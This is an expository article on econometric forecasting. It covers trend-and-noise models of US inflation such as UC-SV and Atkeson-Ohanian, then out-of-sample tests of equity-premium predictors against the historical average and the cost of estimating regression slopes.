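Suppose inflation has been 2% for years and jumps to 4% in the latest quarter. The Atkeson-Ohanian forecast rises to 2.5%. With θ = 0.65 the best forecast is nearly the same, 2.7%, but with θ = 0.25 it is 3.5%. In the 1970s most of a jump in inflation lasted, so a forecaster who averaged over four quarters reacted much too slowly. After 1984 most of a jump was noise, and averaging removed it.

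The estimated variances also imply how much less accurate the equal weights should make the forecast. Four quarters ahead, the MSE of the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast should be about 26% above that of the best forecast with the 1960–1983 variances, and about 7% above it with the later ones. The replay results were close to these predictions for such a small model. In 1970–1983, the Atkeson-Ohanian MSE was 29% above that of a model with θ fixed at 0.25, and in 1984–2004 it was equal to that of a model with θ fixed at 0.65.

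The model matches the data less closely one quarter ahead. After 1984 the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast had an MSE 36% above that of the model with θ = 0.65, although the variances imply a gap of only about 4%. Stock and Watson say their model explains the forecast's poor record at short horizons, but the model uses the same weights at every horizon, so the explanation seems incomplete. Chance could account for the difference between 36% and 4%, because the one-quarter relative MSE has a standard error of 0.29.

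The smaller trend shocks also explain why all the forecasts became more accurate. According to the model, the best four-quarter forecast had an MSE of 1.99 in the first period. Future trend shocks accounted for 1.57 of this, errors in estimating the current trend for 0.32, and future noise for 0.11. In the second period the MSE was 0.35, and future trend shocks contributed only 0.13 of it, so there was much less trend movement that a predictor such as unemployment could help forecast.

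A further problem with autoregressions is that they need many past values to reproduce the model when θ is large. The coefficients in an autoregression in the change of inflation must be −θ, −θ², −θ³ and so on. With θ = 0.25 these are −0.25, −0.06 and −0.02, so one or two past values are enough. With θ = 0.65 they are −0.65, −0.42, −0.27, −0.18 and −0.12, and later ones are still not negligible. The forecaster either omits some of these coefficients or estimates many of them with few data. The Phillips curve forecasts in the replay added unemployment to this kind of autoregression, so its errors carried over to them.

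It is hard to say how much of the Phillips curve's decline this accounts for. When Stock and Watson made the coefficients on past inflation follow the pattern above, the estimated effect of the unemployment gap on inflation still fell by 56% between the periods, compared with 73% without the restriction. Neither fall is statistically significant. Unemployment explained 11% of the remaining variation in inflation in the earlier period and 3% in the later one.

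### Letting the variances change

A single break in 1984 is a crude description, and it gives no guidance on what to do after the next one. Stock and Watson therefore let both variances drift, by making their logarithms follow random walks:

ln ση,ₜ² = ln ση,ₜ₋₁² + vη,ₜ

ln σε,ₜ² = ln σε,ₜ₋₁² + vε,ₜ

This is the UC-SV model, for "unobserved components with stochastic volatility". Its only fixed parameter is γ, the variance of the steps v, set to 0.2. A typical step then raises a variance by a bit over half or cuts it by about a third in one quarter, so the model can adapt quickly. The trend no longer has a simple formula, so a computer simulates many paths for the trend and the variances that are consistent with the data, and the estimate summarizes them.

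The estimated standard deviation of the trend shocks was about 0.5 points from the mid-1950s to around 1970, nearly 1.5 points from then until 1983, and below 0.2 points by 2004. The implied θ was around 0.4 at first, less than 0.25 in the 1970s, and about 0.85 at the end. With θ = 0.85, more than half of the weight belongs on inflation from over a year ago, so by 2004 even the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast put too much weight on the latest year.

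The next table gives the MSE of each four-quarter forecast of the GDP deflator, divided by that of the autoregression.

| Forecast | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| Atkeson-Ohanian | 1.06 | 0.89 |
| θ fixed at 0.25 | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| θ fixed at 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| θ estimated on the last ten years | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| UC-SV | 0.82 | 0.90 |

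UC-SV forecasts roughly as well as the better fixed value of θ in each period, without requiring the forecaster to choose between the values. Stock and Watson chose γ with the whole sample in view, which gave UC-SV some benefit of hindsight, but the version that estimates θ on the last ten years did nearly as well without that benefit. The differences are estimated imprecisely, however. The 0.89 for the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast has a standard error of 0.18.

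With other price indexes, UC-SV was less accurate than the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast after 1984. Its relative MSE was 0.78 for core PCE inflation, 0.87 for all PCE inflation, and 1.06 for the consumer price index, compared with 0.71, 0.74, and 0.78 for Atkeson-Ohanian. The model therefore explains why the random walk is hard to beat after 1984 better than it improves on the random walk's forecasts. The quarterly consumer price index doesn't fit the constant-θ model well in either period, perhaps because of how the quarterly figures average monthly ones.

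An older model provides a more independent check. In 1977 Charles Nelson and William Schwert published a model of the same form, estimated on consumer prices from 1953 to 1971. Stock and Watson applied it to later data without changing its coefficients. Over 1984–2004 it gave the best forecast in 11 of 16 combinations of price index and horizon, ahead of models whose coefficients were updated with new data. This makes sense if trend shocks had returned to roughly their size in the 1950s and 1960s. But nobody in 1984 knew they would, and a forecaster who relied on the model in the late 1970s would have done badly.

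### Adding unemployment to the model

Stella and Stock, in *A State-Dependent Model for Inflation Forecasting*, extend UC-SV to two variables. They split unemployment uₜ into a slowly moving NAIRU, a temporary gap δₜ and measurement error, and let the gap affect inflation:

πₜ = τₜ + λ δₜ + ηₜ

If λ is zero, the model's inflation equation is the same as that of UC-SV. The estimate of λ on data for 1960 to 2011 is −0.37, with a 95% interval from −0.58 to −0.17, so unemployment one point above the NAIRU goes with inflation 0.37 points below its trend. Only three coefficients are estimated, and three other parameters are fixed in advance because the data contain little information about them.

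λ is constant, but the Phillips curve that a forecaster would use is not. A forecaster has to infer the trend and the gap from past inflation and unemployment, and the best weights for doing so depend on the current variances. The implied slope is steep in the 1970s, flat in the 1990s and steep again after 2007, although the uncertainty around it is wide.

Stella and Stock replayed forecasts of the GDP deflator from 1980 to 2011. Four quarters ahead, the RMSE of their two-variable model was 8% below that of the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast but only 1% below that of UC-SV. Most of the improvement thus came from modeling the trend well, and unemployment added little on average. Unemployment helped mainly in the 1990s, when the two-variable model's RMSE was 10% below that of UC-SV. The two models were equal in the 1980s, and the two-variable model was 1% worse from 2000. Eight quarters ahead, it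 was slightly worse than UC-SV over the whole period.

The 1990s result suggests that ordinary Phillips curves, which did badly for much of that decade, failed partly because they treated the trend poorly. Still, one decade is a short test, and the replay used revised data. A variant that also estimated the measurement error in unemployment beat UC-SV by 6% from 2000 to 2011, but a forecaster would have had to pick that variant in advance.

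### Trend estimates since 2020

The inflation surge tested how fast UC-SV adapts. In *Deep-π*, Montes-Galdón (2026) re-estimated it every month from December 2020 to November 2023 and used it to forecast US consumer price inflation over the following twelve months. At twelve quarterly dates in 2021–2023, UC-SV had an RMSE of 2.68 points, compared with 3.25 for the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast. An autoregression with twelve monthly lags did better than both, at 2.12.

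UC-SV forecasts were too low by 1.2 points on average while inflation was rising and too high by 1.9 points while it was falling. The model forecasts that inflation will stay at its current trend, so it cannot predict a return to normal. An autoregression probably won here, after losing in calmer decades, because it can predict that return.

UC-SV also overreacted. In March 2022 it estimated the trend at 10.7%, but when Montes-Galdón estimated the model with data up to 2025, the trend peaked at only 7.3%. A run of large surprises raises the model's estimate of the trend variance, which lowers θ and puts more weight on the latest months. *State Space Model Programming in Turing.jl* (2025) describes a related weakness, that large one-off errors can register as jumps in volatility when nothing lasting has changed. *Forecasting US Inflation Using Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2022) finds that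 UC-SV is hard to beat in normal times, but a more flexible model of past inflation does much better in turbulent ones.

One remedy is to use more detailed data. Stock and Watson's *Core Inflation and Trend Inflation* applies the approach to 17 categories of consumer spending, each with its own trend and noise. A category gets more weight if it is a large part of spending and its inflation is smooth. In recent estimates from the Richmond Fed's *Are We There Yet?*, energy has a weight near zero, while housing and food together have about half the weight, two to three times their shares of spending. The estimated trend peaked at 5.9% in the third quarter of 2022 and stayed between 2.5% and 3.0% from the third quarter of 2023 to the end of 2025.

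A trend estimate of this kind is also a forecast, and it can differ from the random walk's. PCE prices rose 3.1% over the year to January 2026, so the Atkeson-Ohanian forecast for the next year was 3.1%, a little above the trend. The latest trend estimate is uncertain. The New York Fed runs a monthly version of the 17-category model, and its estimate rose from 2.4% in November 2025 to 2.8% in December, according to Reuters' *New York Fed inflation measure heats up in December* (2026). Gaps in the data from the shutdown made the trend in those months especially hard to estimate, so the New York Fed's *Seeing Through the Shutdown’s Missing Inflation Data* (2026) used an extended version of the model. *Stuck in Place* (Sahm, 2026) uses a different method, based on the middle of the range of price changes, and puts underlying inflation at 2.5% in early December 2026, with hardly any movement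 in two years.

### What made the trend steadier

The trend-and-noise model describes how inflation changed but doesn't explain why. Stock and Watson call a change in monetary policy the obvious explanation for the smaller trend shocks, but add that "obvious explanations are not always the right ones". The structure of the economy also changed, financial markets deepened, and economic shocks may have become milder. Their model fits equally well whichever of these explanations is true. Eo, Uzeda and Wong (2022) use separate trends for goods and services to find which sector the change in trend volatility came from, which can narrow the search for a cause.

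The cause of the steady trend matters to forecasters. If better policy made the trend steady, the random walk and similar forecasts should keep working for as long as the policy lasts, but if the cause was a run of mild shocks, it could end at any time. Forecasters can't use UC-SV to tell these cases apart in advance. Its variances follow random walks, so it always predicts that the trend will remain about as steady as it is now, and that prediction changes only after several large forecast errors.

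## Stock-return predictors tested against the historical average on past data

Forecasting the equity premium with its historical average makes sense if the true premium is constant, as most economists once believed. In 1988 John Campbell and Robert Shiller found a sizable relation between the ratio of share prices to dividends or earnings and later returns. *Forecast Agnostic Portfolios* notes that a vast literature followed. In 2001 Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson described the predictability of stock returns as "now widely accepted". But when Welch and Goyal tested the main predictors on data up to 2005, most of them forecast worse than the historical average.

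### Why these variables might predict returns

Valuation ratios compare share prices with dividends, earnings or the accounting ("book") value of companies. If prices are high relative to dividends, either dividends must grow quickly or future returns must be low, so a low dividend-price ratio may point to low returns. Interest rates move with the business cycle, and investors may demand a higher premium for holding stocks in recessions, when their jobs and incomes are at risk, so rates may help predict returns. Managers prefer to sell new shares when they think the price is too high, so heavy share issuance may come before poor returns. The consumption-wealth ratio, known as cay, may predict returns because households that expect high returns on their savings can spend more of their current wealth and income.

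These arguments imply the sign of the coefficient β in a predictive regression but not its size, so a forecaster has to estimate the size from past returns.

### The annual test

Earlier papers had each used their own variables, periods and techniques. Welch and Goyal ran the same tests on all the predictors. They used annual data from 1872 and the usual S&P 500 measure of the premium, in logarithms. Risk-free short-term government debt did not exist before the 1920s, so for the early years they estimated a bill rate from the interest rate on commercial paper, which is short-term company debt.

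Welch and Goyal started the replayed forecasts twenty years after each variable's data began. A second version started in 1965, and a third dropped all data from before 1927. To judge significance, they simulated 10,000 histories in which the predictor had no effect on returns but changed as slowly as the real one. They counted a result as significant only if few of these histories produced a result as good.

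Twelve of the seventeen regressions with a fixed set of predictors had no significant in-sample fit over the full record, even at the 10% level. These included the regressions on dividend and earnings ratios, interest rates and inflation. The table shows some of the main results. Its last column is the RMSE of the historical average minus that of the model, in percentage points, so a positive number means the model was more accurate.

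| Predictor | Data from | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² | Out-of-sample R², last 30 years | RMSE gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | 1872 | 0.49% | −2.06% | −15.14% | −0.11 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 1872 | 1.08% | −1.78% | −5.98% | −0.08 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 1921 | 3.20% | −1.72% | −29.31% | −0.01 |
| Investment-capital ratio | 1947 | 6.63% | −1.77% | −18.02% | +0.07 |
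| Net share issuance | 1927 | 8.15% | −5.07% | −8.63% | −0.26 |
| Shares as a fraction of all new securities | 1927 | 9.15% | 2.04% | −15.33% | +0.30 |
| All predictors except cay | 1927 | 13.81% | −139.03% | – | −5.97 |
| cay, with hindsight | 1945 | 15.72% | 16.78% | 7.60% | +1.61 |
| cay, without hindsight | 1945 | – | −4.33% | −12.39% | −0.14 |

Over the full record, most single predictors did only slightly worse than the historical average. The dividend-price ratio's RMSE was just 0.11 points higher, on returns with a standard deviation of nearly 18 points. Its R² of −2.06% makes the gap look larger, partly because Welch and Goyal subtract a penalty for the extra coefficient, which accounts for almost one percentage point. The same penalty gives the investment-capital ratio, which compares companies' new investment with their existing capital, a negative R² even though its errors were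 slightly smaller than the average's. The penalty is hard to justify out of sample, because the forecast errors already include any error from estimating another coefficient. But the penalty is far too small to explain the results for the last thirty years.

The regression on all predictors has the best in-sample fit of any regression a forecaster could have run, but by far the worst forecasts. Its first forecasts relied on more than a dozen coefficients estimated from about twenty annual observations, so least squares mostly fitted noise. A forecaster could instead have used, each year, the combination of predictors with the smallest forecast errors so far, but this method had an out-of-sample R² of −22.50%.

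### How to read the cumulative-error plot

For each predictor, Welch and Goyal plotted the running total of the historical average's squared errors minus the model's, and they urged later researchers to do the same. The line rises when the model is more accurate. Suppose stocks have beaten bills by an average of 5 points a year, and the model forecasts no difference. If stocks then return 30 points less than bills, the squared errors are 1,225 for the average and 900 for the model, and the line rises by 325. If stocks instead return 8 points more than bills, the squared errors are 9 and 64, and the line falls by 55. It would take almost six such years to cancel the model's gain from the one crash.

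The plot also lets readers check any period, not just the one the researcher chose. If the line is higher at the later of two dates, the model beat the historical average between them. For a dependable predictor, the line would rise, though unevenly, through most of the record, including the last few decades, and the rise would not be due to one short episode. Welch and Goyal found no annual predictor that met these conditions and also had a significant in-sample fit.

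The line for the dividend-price ratio falls slightly from 1905 to the Second World War, rises until 1975, stays level until the mid-1990s and then falls. A researcher with data for 1937 to 1984 would have found the ratio to be a successful predictor. In the 1990s, prices rose so far above dividends that the monthly version of the regression predicted a negative premium from January 1992 onwards, through one of the strongest stock markets on record.

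### The oil shock of 1973–1975

More than half of the dividend-price ratio's gain over the historical average in its best years came from the recession that followed the oil shock of 1973. The S&P 500 fell 41%, from 108.29 in October 1973 to 63.54 in September 1974, then recovered to 95.19 by June 1975. About half of the investment-capital ratio's gain came from the same episode. The success of shares as a fraction of all new securities, the only annual predictor with significant out-of-sample results, also came from this episode. In monthly data, the term spread (the long-term interest rate minus the short-term one) gained more in these months than in the whole test, so it did worse than the historical average over the rest.

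Welch and Goyal argue that because the good forecasts came in consecutive months of one unusual event, they are much weaker evidence than the same number of scattered successes. But they also note that an investor would value a model that gives warning of such an event, and that nobody could have known in advance which years to leave out. Their stronger argument is that no annual model that a forecaster could have used did well in the thirty years after 1975.

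Noisy coefficient estimates don't fully explain why the predictors lost to the historical average. If they did, the forecasts should have improved as data accumulated, but most predictors did well early and badly late. Even with coefficients estimated on the whole record, the dividend-price regression fitted the last thirty years worse than a constant did, with an R² of −4.80%. John Cochrane and others defended the predictors by arguing that a variable that does predict returns can easily fail an out-of-sample test.

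### Hindsight in the consumption-wealth ratio

Lettau and Ludvigson built cay from the tendency of consumption, wealth and income to move together over long periods. With all three in logarithms,

cayₜ = cₜ − βₐ aₜ − βᵧ yₜ

where c is consumption, a is wealth and y is income. Consumption above its usual relation to the other two gives a positive cay, which should come before high returns. Lettau and Ludvigson estimated the weights βₐ and βᵧ once, on all their data, and updated only the coefficient that links cay to returns.

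With those weights, the out-of-sample R² is 16.78%, far above that of any other annual predictor. With weights estimated only from data up to each forecast date, it falls to −4.33%, so the advantage over the historical average came from knowing the weights in advance. One can defend the original version as a description of households, who may know how their spending relates to their wealth without running a regression. That would suggest that expected returns vary, but it doesn't help a forecaster.

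A related monthly model uses consumption, wealth and income as three separate predictors, so it doesn't need fixed weights. It did slightly better than the historical average once Welch and Goyal replaced its negative forecasts with zero, as Campbell and Thompson had proposed. But the government publishes these figures one to two months late, and when Welch and Goyal delayed the data by one month, the model did worse than the average.

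### Monthly and five-year forecasts

Welch and Goyal ran eighteen regressions on monthly data, which provide many more observations. Eleven had significant in-sample fit when they used ordinary returns instead of log returns. Only three had a positive out-of-sample R²: the term spread (0.22%), shares as a fraction of new securities (0.14%), and inflation (0.01%). Replacing negative forecasts with zero helped several others, including the dividend-price ratio and the Treasury bill rate. But over the last thirty years, the most promising of these restricted models all had a negative out-of-sample R², between −0.41% and −1.09%.

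One predictor compares the valuations of stocks that swing more than the market with those of stocks that swing less. Its forecasts were no better than the historical average's from 1957 to August 2001, and all of its gain came later. Even this record depended on setting negative forecasts to zero in 66 particular months between 1957 and 1963, and Welch and Goyal could not explain why those months mattered so much. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* mentions that the series stopped in 2002, so new data are unlikely to settle the matter.

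The best results came from forecasts of the premium over the next five years. The investment-capital ratio had an out-of-sample R² of 12.99% over the full test and 28.00% over the last thirty years. At the end of 1997, it implied a total premium of about −1% for 1998–2002, while the historical average implied 31%. The actual premium was −23%. However, a test of about forty years contains only eight separate five-year periods, and the ratio's success depends on a single crash.

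Welch and Goyal also tried many variations to check whether their choices had put the predictors at a disadvantage. They averaged dividends and earnings over up to ten years, which gave 90 combinations of ratio, period and horizon. Of these, 27 were significant in-sample. Five of the 27 also had significant gains out-of-sample, but none of the five did well in the last thirty years. Better statistical corrections for slow-moving predictors made more of them significant in-sample but did not improve the forecasts.

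### Newer predictors and a second test

Researchers kept proposing predictors after 2008. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested 29 variables from 26 later papers, along with the original 17, on data through 2021. More than a third of the new variables no longer had a significant in-sample fit, and half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample.

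This test was easy because the data included the years in which researchers had discovered each variable. The original samples ended between 2000 and 2017, so a variable only had to avoid doing very badly in the few years that followed. Simple mistakes in the original papers don't explain the failures. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov reproduced the published results of all but two papers using the original data, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*.

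The same article lists five variables that still predicted returns significantly in the working-paper version, which used data to 2020. The next table compares them with five well-known predictors that failed, using figures from *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, by Welch, Goyal and Zafirov. The last two columns give the estimated β in each half of the sample, and these estimates are comparable only within a row. The table shows one of the two versions of the annual tests that Welch and colleagues ran.

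| Predictor | Frequency | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² | β, first half | β, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals | Annual | 12.82% | 16.68% | 4.70 | 7.16 |
| Fourth-quarter consumption growth | Annual | 6.37% | 6.85% | −3.46 | −4.78 |
| Credit standards | Quarterly | 4.52% | 2.61% | −2.20 | −1.24 |
| Investment-capital ratio | Quarterly | 3.90% | 2.26% | −2.17 | −0.93 |
| Treasury bill rate | Monthly | 0.26% | 0.14% | −0.50 | −0.26 |
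| Dividend-price ratio | Monthly | 0.14% | −0.12% | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Earnings-price ratio | Monthly | 0.31% | −1.24% | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Variance risk premium | Monthly | 0.03% | −8.88% | 1.03 | −0.08 |
| cay | Quarterly | 0.17% | −11.57% | 2.64 | −0.54 |
| Shares as a fraction of new securities | Annual | 3.70% | −15.68% | −8.05 | 2.03 |

Accruals are the part of companies' reported earnings that has not yet arrived as cash. Most of their success as a predictor comes from the crash of 2000–2002. The measure of credit standards comes from a Federal Reserve survey of how freely banks lend, and loose standards tend to come before low returns. Much of its success comes from its first four years, and its in-sample fit is not quite significant. Fourth-quarter consumption growth has the steadiest record of the five. When people increase their spending strongly late in the year, stocks tend to do poorly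 the next year. In the trading strategies that Goyal, Welch and Zafirov tried, none of the five significantly outperformed simply holding stocks.

The most cited new predictor is the variance risk premium, which is the difference between the volatility implied by option prices and the volatility that stocks show. A significant in-sample fit did not guarantee good forecasts. One measure of investor sentiment was significant in-sample at the 1% level, but its out-of-sample R² was −1.24%.

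### Chance finds

One explanation for these failures is that most of the relations never existed. Researchers have searched the same American return history for decades, and journals prefer to publish positive results. At the 10% level, between four and five of 46 useless variables would pass any one test by luck, which is close to the five that held up. Four of those five passed both an in-sample and an out-of-sample test, which is harder to do by luck, but journals had published the variables for their good fit to much of the same data, which makes passing by luck easier.

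Researchers have searched more widely than the number of published variables suggests. *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024) examines equity-premium prediction, where a researcher chooses a sample, a frequency, a horizon and an estimation method, and each choice can change the result. Recent evidence on predictability depends on the horizon, and simple methods exaggerate predictability at long horizons. The paper calls the debate "likely impossible to settle". In an early example of a wide search, Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann tried 512 combinations of nine predictors in a 1995 study. They found that investors could have profited, especially in the volatile 1970s, but did not use the historical average as a benchmark.

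Slow-moving predictors are more likely to seem to work by chance. Suppose the true premium drifts up and down over decades for unobserved reasons. An unrelated variable that also drifts will sometimes move with it for thirty years, and a researcher who tries enough variables will find one that did. Wayne Ferson, Sergei Sarkissian and Timothy Simin concluded from this that many published regressions may be spurious, and recommended a stricter significance threshold. Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov disagreed, arguing that returns are so noisy that such an accidental match is unlikely, although the same noise would keep a true predictor from forecasting well.

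The cleanest test of a predictor uses data from after its discovery. In 2008 Welch and Goyal reserved judgment on only one annual predictor, shares as a fraction of newly issued securities, which then had an out-of-sample R² of 2.04%. With fifteen more years of data, the figure was −15.68% in one version of the test and −0.32% in the other. Malcolm Baker and Jeffrey Wurgler had proposed the variable as evidence that companies sell shares at good moments. Companies may have done so in the past even if the variable is not much use for forecasting.

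### Relations that change

The predictors' relations with returns may also have been real but unstable. The estimates of β for cay and the variance risk premium changed sign between the two halves of the sample, and the estimate for the earnings-price ratio fell almost to zero. This pattern doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a variable that researchers picked after it predicted returns by chance in early data would also have a large β in the first half and a small one in the second. Traders who learn of a real relation can also remove it by trading on it.

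The investment-capital ratio is better evidence that predictive relations change over time. John Cochrane proposed it in 1991. It forecast poorly from 1975 to 1998 and then improved, long after he proposed it. A relation that arose by chance has no particular reason to reappear, though among 46 variables a few may do so by chance.

Statistical tests for breaks give mixed results. Welch and Goyal ran a test that tracks the build-up of squared errors. With data starting in 1927, it rejected stability for every monthly model and all but three annual ones. But this test also reacts to changes in volatility, and stocks were much more volatile in the 1930s than afterwards, so the rejections don't prove that any β changed. Chang-Jin Kim, James Morley and Charles Nelson found no break in post-war returns taken on their own.

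Martin Lettau and Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh looked for breaks in the predictor instead, and found that the normal level of the dividend-price ratio had shifted, with a large fall in the early 1990s. A forecaster who compared the ratio in the late 1990s with its old average would have concluded that stocks were extremely expensive, even though much of the fall was permanent. After they adjusted the ratio for these shifts, its in-sample relation to returns was strong and stable. But a forecaster cannot tell in real time how large a shift will turn out to be, and forecasts with the adjusted ratio still had trouble beating the historical average of returns.

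Predictability may also depend on the state of the economy. Sam Henkel, Spencer Martin and Federico Nardari reported in 2011 that in the G7 countries dividend yields and interest rates predicted returns almost exclusively during recessions. This fits the large gains of 1973–1975, and it makes economic sense if investors' willingness to bear risk changes most in bad times. To use this pattern, a forecaster has to know that a recession is under way, but the committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 1, 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Most of the fall in stock prices had already happened by then.

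A more flexible idea is that stock returns are predictable only in short "pockets" of months or a few years. To find them, a researcher estimates β mainly from recent observations and checks whether the resulting forecasts have lately beaten the historical average. Over the whole record, these forecasts show no gain over the average, and outside the pockets they always do worse. They are therefore useful only if a forecaster can recognize a pocket while it lasts. Nusret Cakici and colleagues re-examined the best-known evidence for pockets and found that the code did not match the published method. When they corrected the code, the results weakened considerably.

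Tests of the average may also miss some relations. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) accepts that the historical mean is hard to beat as a forecast of the average premium, but cites evidence that many variables help to predict the premium's quantiles. The 5% quantile, for example, is the level that the premium falls below in only one month out of twenty. Investors could use quantile forecasts to judge risk even if the expected return never changed.

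### Evidence from other countries

Data from foreign stock markets can help show whether a predictor worked in American data only by chance. In 1999, Peter Bossaerts and Pierre Hillion tested forecasts for fourteen countries and found that the dividend yield failed out of sample. But they tested only 1990 to 1995, when the dividend yield was already known to do badly, and the fourteen markets tend to rise and fall together. Kenneth Fisher and Meir Statman tested trading rules that move money out of stocks when price-earnings ratios or dividend yields cross a fixed threshold, and none worked reliably across countries. In-sample results for recessions in the G7 are more favorable, but those countries also share many of their recessions.

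### A new predictor from 2026

Researchers still propose variables that beat the average. Babiak, Baruník and Kurka (2026), in *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns*, use the returns of 6,770 American stocks over five-minute intervals. For each stock and day they calculate

skewness = √78 × Σ r³ / (Σ r²)^(3/2)

where r is the return in each of the day's 78 intervals. The result is positive if the stock's largest moves were mostly upward and negative if they were mostly downward. They then take the gap between stocks with high and low skewness, averaged over the last five trading days of the month. A wide gap tends to come before low market returns.

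From December 2000 to December 2022, one version of this variable had an in-sample R² of 4.09% for the next month's return and 11.18% for returns over the next six months. It also beat the historical average out of sample, while most of the 50 established predictors that Babiak and colleagues tested for comparison did poorly. The results did not depend on recessions.

A monthly R² of 4% calls for caution because it is about eight times the level that would already matter to an investor. The sample has 265 months, or 44 separate six-month periods, and an out-of-sample test has to use some of them for the first estimates. The one-month result has a t-statistic of −2.95. A variable with no effect would produce one that large about three times in a thousand, but the chance that at least one of 50 such variables would do so is around 15% if they are independent. The three-month result, with a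 t-statistic of −4.04, would still be significant after allowing for 50 variables, though its returns overlap from month to month.

Skewness dispersion predicts returns only in months with Federal Reserve policy announcements. Babiak and colleagues attribute this to investors who learn some of the news early and trade on it before the rest of the market. Skewness dispersion moves most closely with the amount of short selling (bets that share prices will fall), which would fit that explanation. In tests by Welch and colleagues, short selling had an out-of-sample R² of 0.74%, but its in-sample fit was not significant. Returns since December 2022 would test skewness dispersion better than any further analysis of the original sample.

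## Calculation and simulation: how a true predictor can lose to an average

Some of the predictors that lost to the historical average in Welch and Goyal's tests probably never predicted returns. But a predictor with a real and stable relation to returns can also lose, because the forecaster has to estimate its strength from very noisy data. A short calculation shows how much data a true predictor needs to beat the average. Economists have extended the argument with simulations. They generate thousands of artificial histories, built so that the predictor works, and count how often the average still wins.

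### The cost of estimating a slope

Suppose that the regression rₜ₊₁ = α + β xₜ + εₜ₊₁ is correct and that the forecaster has T past observations. A least-squares line always passes through the averages of the data, so the two competing forecasts are

historical average: r̄

model: r̄ + β̂ (x − x̄)

where x is the predictor's value today, x̄ is its past average and β̂ is the estimated slope. Subtract each forecast from the return that follows, and the errors are

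historical average: ε − ε̄ + β (x − x̄)

model: ε − ε̄ + (β − β̂) (x − x̄)

where ε is the coming surprise and ε̄ is the average of past surprises. The historical average misses everything that the predictor could have explained. The model misses only the error in its slope, multiplied by the distance of the predictor from its average.

Now square the errors and take expected values. If σ² is the variance of the surprises, the variance of the estimated slope is about σ² / (T Var(x)), so

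MSE of the historical average ≈ σ² + σ²/T + β² Var(x)

MSE of the model ≈ σ² + σ²/T + σ²/T

The model therefore wins on average only if β² Var(x) is greater than σ²/T. The true R² of the regression is β² Var(x) / (β² Var(x) + σ²), so the condition becomes

T > (1 − R²) / R²

With K predictors, each slope adds about σ²/T. If the predictors together give the same R², the model needs K times as much data.

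If the true monthly R² is 0.5%, which would already matter to an investor, a model with one predictor needs 0.995 / 0.005 = 199 months of data, or almost 17 years, to forecast as well as the historical average. With ten predictors and the same combined R², it needs 1,990 months, or about 166 years, which is longer than the American record that starts in 1872. The table gives the break-even point for other cases.

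| True R² | One predictor | Three predictors | Ten predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% a month | 17 years | 50 years | 166 years |
| 1% a month | 8 years | 25 years | 83 years |
| 4% a year | 24 years | 72 years | 240 years |
| 10% a year | 9 years | 27 years | 90 years |

At the break-even point, the true slope equals one standard error of its estimate, so the estimate would be significant at the 5% level only about 17% of the time.

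Estimation error makes in-sample fit look better by about as much as it makes forecasts worse. The estimated slope partly fits noise, which lowers the model's in-sample MSE by σ²/T. With 199 months and a true R² of 0.5%, the regression would therefore have an expected in-sample R² of about 1% and an expected out-of-sample R² of zero. This gap can arise even if the researcher makes no mistake and the economy doesn't change.

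A replay averages over many values of T. If the forecasts start after 20 years and continue until year 80, the expected out-of-sample R² of the same predictor is about 0.3%. Over those sixty years, bad luck alone would make a forecaster who knew both the true average and the true slope lose about 17% of the time to one who knew only the average.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the relation is linear, that β never changes, and that the model and the average use the same years of data. It also assumes that the surprises have a constant variance, are unrelated to each other, and are unrelated to the predictor at every date. Dividend and earnings ratios violate the last assumption, because a surprise rise in prices lowers the ratio.

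T also has to be large relative to K. If the predictors are normally distributed and independent from year to year, the exact cost of K slopes is

σ² × K (1 + 1/T) / (T − K − 2)

For twelve slopes and twenty years, this is 2.1σ², whereas the approximation Kσ²/T gives only 0.6σ². The larger figure explains much of the out-of-sample R² of −139% for Welch and Goyal's regression on all predictors.

In *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025) make a similar calculation for trading profits. They measure performance by the Sharpe ratio, average profit divided by the standard deviation of profit. In a simulation based on commodity futures, a strategy with many estimated coefficients and ten years of past data kept only about 30% of its in-sample Sharpe ratio on new data. They also applied their method to the equity-premium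 predictors collected by Goyal, Welch and Zafirov. There too, adding predictors increased overfitting and using a longer record reduced it.

### The average is imprecise too

Annual premiums have a standard deviation of 17.79%, so a historical average over 30 years has a standard error of 17.79 / √30, or about 3.2 percentage points. If the average is 5%, the true premium could easily be 0% or 10%.

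This error doesn't help the model, because a regression has to estimate the same average, so the σ²/T term appears in both MSEs above. But the error does make good outside information about the average valuable. A forecaster who knew the true premium would have an out-of-sample R² of about 3.2% against a 30-year average, without using any predictor.

A Phillips curve with a constant and three slopes has four coefficients to estimate, which adds about 4σ²/T to its expected squared forecast error. The random-walk forecast of inflation has none. For four-quarter forecasts, the added error can be larger than the number of observations suggests because the observations overlap, so sixty quarters of data may contain little more information than fifteen separate years. With T = 15, the Phillips curve would have to explain about a fifth of the squared change in inflation just to match the random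 walk.

### Slow-moving predictors

The forecaster also learns less from a year of data if the predictor hardly moves. The exact calculation replaces T Var(x) with Σ(x − x̄)², the sum of the predictor's squared deviations from its average so far. If the predictor stays high for decades, the forecaster has few low values to compare with the high ones, even with many years of data.

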